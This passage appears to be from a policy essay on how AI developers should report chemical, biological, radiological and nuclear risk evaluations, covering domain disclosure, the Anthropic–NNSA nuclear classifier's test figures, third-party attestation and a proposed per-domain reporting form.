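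That option is weaker for models with downloadable weights, because the developer can't recall copies that people already have. Naming the domain could then help attackers for as long as the model remains useful. Defenders would also need the warning more, since they couldn't rely on the developer's safeguards. The developer should therefore at least tell the relevant agencies before releasing the weights.

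### Silence can also reveal the domain

A developer might decide to name the domain when it is biology, which everyone expects, and say nothing otherwise. This would be a mistake, because readers could learn from the silence. Suppose that attackers initially think a near-threshold warning has an 80% chance of being about biology, 10% chemistry, 5% radiological weapons and 5% nuclear weapons. If they know the developer's habit, a warning with no domain rules out biology, and the chance that it concerns chemistry becomes:

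0.10 / (0.10 + 0.05 + 0.05) = 50%

The radiological and nuclear chances each rise to 25%, so the developer would have drawn attention to the domains it wanted to protect. If it never named a domain, the chances would not change, but defenders would learn nothing either.

If a developer published chemical results only while they were reassuring, their sudden absence would suggest that the risk had risen. A developer can avoid this by setting a disclosure rule before it sees the results and following it whether or not they are reassuring. For example, it could report every domain in every system card, or report each one after the same fixed delay.

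### Uncertain ratings and shared safeguards

Developers also have reasons unrelated to attackers for combining domains, such as the concern that a few expert ratings can look more precise than they are. A published chemical score based on three people, as with Claude Mythos 5.1, might give readers too much confidence. But Anthropic already plots the individual ratings in its card, and a joint judgment makes the weakness of the chemical evidence harder to see without making that evidence stronger. Reporting "below the threshold, low confidence, three experts" would imply less precision than a score while still giving readers more information than a joint rating.

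Privacy is a more serious concern, because there are so few specialists that colleagues might be able to guess who they were. STREAM lets developers leave out anything likely to identify individual graders. A developer could do the same for its red-team experts, giving their number and field but not their employers.

According to the Frontier Model Forum, some experts want developers to publish more when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability. There is less to hide, and outsiders need the evidence to check the claim. Anthropic makes such a claim when it judges Mythos 5.1 to be below CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons. By this reasoning, the chemical evidence behind that judgment should be relatively safe to publish. Adding a line about chemistry would reveal less than the biological results in the model's card, where Anthropic reports how the model did on each criterion of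 a test about evading DNA screening.

Which domain is responsible for a risk rating matters less to ordinary users when the same safeguards apply regardless, as with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the same chemical and biological protections as Claude Opus 5.

However, Anthropic's safeguards as a whole vary by domain. Anthropic has a separate filter for nuclear weapons, and the extra limits on Mythos 5.1 apply to biology. Vetted life scientists can have some of those limits relaxed through a Life Sciences Verification Program. All of this is public, so an attacker can already see where the company has put its strongest protections.

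### The nuclear partnership

Secrecy is most justified for nuclear weapons, but Anthropic and the NNSA, the US nuclear security agency, have made a good deal public about their work in this domain. They began working together in early 2024, though Anthropic has given both February and April as the start. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) gave the first public account that November. It reported that NNSA specialists had been trying to get dangerous nuclear information out of Claude 3 Sonnet in a top-secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model.

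Anthropic says in the Claude Opus 4 card that the NNSA gives it only high-level metrics and guidance. The company therefore could not release a detailed account of the nuclear tests.

After a year of testing, Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) began to build a classifier for nuclear conversations. *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes how they did this without exchanging secrets. The NNSA wrote a list of warning signs at a classification level that let it share the list with Anthropic, which turned it into a classifier. Anthropic could not show the agency real users' conversations to prove that the classifier worked, so it used example prompts from the NNSA to generate hundreds of artificial ones, and the agency checked whether the classifier had labelled them correctly.

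Anthropic published the results in August 2025. The classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons queries, raised no false alarms, and was right 96.2% of the time overall. The last figure is the one that Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported, rounded to 96%. It depends on the mix of prompts, which a reader can work out. If p is the share of prompts that were about weapons, and all the errors were missed weapons queries, then:

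1 − p × (1 − 0.948) = 0.962, so p ≈ 0.73

Nearly three quarters of the test prompts were therefore about weapons, whereas most real nuclear conversations are harmless. If there were 300 prompts in total, only about 80 were harmless. Finding no false alarms among those 80 is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of almost 4%. If one real nuclear conversation in 1,000 were dangerous, even a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about ten false alarms for every dangerous conversation the classifier caught.

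The classifier raised some false alarms when Anthropic tried it on a portion of Claude's traffic. It flagged conversations about Middle East news. A second tool cleared these after reviewing several flagged conversations together. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own red teamers, who did not know it was running.

All these figures describe a safeguard. Anthropic has not published the list of warning signs, the NNSA's findings, or any statement of how much nuclear help its models could give without the classifier. Withholding the list is clearly right, since an attacker could use it to avoid detection, and the detailed findings may well be classified. But outsiders can't tell from what has been published whether the NNSA considers a particular model dangerous, or even whether it has tested the latest one.

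The agency could address the second question without revealing a finding by confirming which models it has tested and when. It could also say whether it objects to a model's release, but it would have to do so for every model, because silence about one would reveal its answer. Some nuclear results are not classified. For example, OpenAI's published ratings for o1 came from a test that used no classified information.

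### Four levels of disclosure

Suppose a developer finds that a model is close to its chemical threshold. The table gives invented examples of how the developer could report this finding more or less openly.

| Level of disclosure | What the public would read |
|---|---|
| Full results to a regulator only | "We have given our CBRN results to the regulator." |
| A third party's public statement | "An independent institute saw our unpublished chemical results and agrees that the model is below the threshold." |
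| Domain and broad band | "Chemical: approaching the threshold. Biological: well below." |
| Full scores | "Seven chemical experts rated the model's help from 1 to 3 out of 4, with a median of 2. Our threshold is 4." |

Reporting the results only to a regulator carries little risk of helping an attacker unless someone leaks them. The EU's AI Office already receives this kind of detail from companies that follow the Code of Practice. But the public has to trust that the regulator has read the results, employs someone who understands chemical weapons, and would act if it disagreed with the company. Hospitals and chemical suppliers would get no warning unless the regulator gave them one.

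Under STREAM, a developer loses no marks for leaving out sensitive information if it gives the information to an independent party, such as a government AI security institute, and says so in its report. The independent party then makes a statement, or attestation, about what it saw, which gives the public a second opinion. McCaslin and colleagues suggest this for methods of getting around safeguards, for instance, which would be dangerous to publish but which reviewers need to judge whether the developer tested its model hard enough.

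A third party's attestation may confirm only that it received the chemical results, or it may endorse the company's conclusion. Either is of little use to readers who don't know what the third party saw. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* sets a good example in another risk area, the automation of research. METR drew on a version of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that included five passages omitted from the public version, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. It tries to mark where this private evidence affected its conclusions, and has promised a further review if Anthropic's final changes to the public report materially affect METR's opinions.

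Attestation has its own risks. More people have to keep the secret, the public has to rely on an organisation whose work it can't fully check, and the developer may choose that organisation. Separate statements on chemistry and biology would help, because an institute with excellent virologists might otherwise vouch for a chemical finding it was not equipped to judge. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* called for an independent assessment of that model and cited SecureBio's review of an earlier Anthropic risk report as an example to follow. Anthropic (2026) accepted the general principle in June 2026, when it proposed that governments require frontier developers to bring in outside evaluators and disclose results.

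Naming the domain and giving a broad risk band is the least detailed way to report results that still tells emergency planners what to prepare for. It risks drawing attackers' attention to that domain, particularly if the domain is unexpected. Because broad bands hide gradual change, the developer could also report whether the model has moved closer to the next band since the last release, which would help defenders far more than attackers.

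Full scores let outsiders check the developer's reasoning and track results in a domain over time. They can also show an attacker which steps of an attack a model helps with most, or help them choose between models. How much a score helps an attacker depends on the test. The Frontier Model Forum recommends publishing results on public benchmarks in full, but only summaries of results from private test sets. Anyone with access to a model can run a public benchmark on it, so withholding that score protects very little. However, the developer's own score may be higher if it tested a version without safeguards.

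Developers can combine these options. For most findings, it would be sensible to give the regulator full results, provide an attestation for evidence too sensitive to publish, and report a band for each domain in the system card. If a developer discovers an unexpected danger that it hasn't fixed, it should tell the relevant agencies immediately and publish the domain once the danger is fixed.

### A form with one row per domain

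A short form could make this kind of reporting routine. The one below is an unofficial example, filled in from the contents list and the chemical and biological section of the Mythos 5.1 card. An empty cell means those parts of the card contain no answer for that domain.

| Domain | Tested? | By whom | Kind of evidence | Result against the thresholds | Confidence | What is withheld | Who has seen it |
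|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | Yes | Three experts | Red teaming | CB-2: below (joint judgment) | | | |
| Biological | Yes | Anthropic, red-team experts, Frontier Design Group, Dyno Therapeutics | Red teaming, tabletop exercise, automated tests | CB-1: may have reached it. CB-2: below | | Genetic sequences used in two tests | Dyno Therapeutics |
| Radiological | | | | | | | |
| Nuclear | | | | | | | |

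The evidence column would be easier to compare across companies if they all used the same terms, such as the Frontier Model Forum's three types of assessment: comparison with an earlier model, bottleneck test and threat simulation.

The two confidence cells are empty because Anthropic expresses its confidence only for both domains together. It holds the CB-2 judgment "with some uncertainty", and says doing the red teaming on an earlier version of the model modestly reduced its confidence. It doesn't say whether it is much surer about biology than about chemistry. The exercise with its own science fellows would not fit in either row, because the card doesn't list a domain for it.

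The form also has no chemical result for CB-1, because the tests Anthropic cites for that threshold are biological. Readers can't tell whether Anthropic thinks the model could also help someone with basic training make a known chemical weapon. This is the most sensitive gap, and Anthropic might have a good reason not to fill it. If so, it could write "withheld" and name an outside body that had seen the result.

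The radiological and nuclear rows are empty. The contents list of Anthropic's earlier card for Claude Opus 4.5 had a heading for CBRN risks, whereas the one for Mythos 5.1 mentions only chemical and biological risks. The NNSA may still have tested the model in the other two domains and kept the results, or Anthropic may have reported results elsewhere. An entry such as "not tested", "tested by the NNSA, results held there" or "see our other report" would show whether the model was tested and where the results are. None of these entries would give an attacker technical help, and the partnership with the NNSA is already public.

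The last two columns are the easiest to complete safely. Anthropic already publishes similar information, though not by domain. The *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) opens by stating that the company removed proprietary information, information that could enable attackers, and unfinished analysis. Only the second is a security reason. By contrast, the contents list of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report has an entry that reads only "[Appendix redacted]" and doesn't give the appendix's subject.

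In the Mythos 5.1 form, the only two filled cells don't concern attackers. Anthropic explains that the genetic sequences in the two tests are unpublished, so the model can't have seen them in training. For chemistry, readers don't know whether Anthropic is withholding evidence beyond three experts' ratings or has none. Saying that it has none would help other researchers see where more testing is needed, and if it does have more, it could say who outside the company has examined it.
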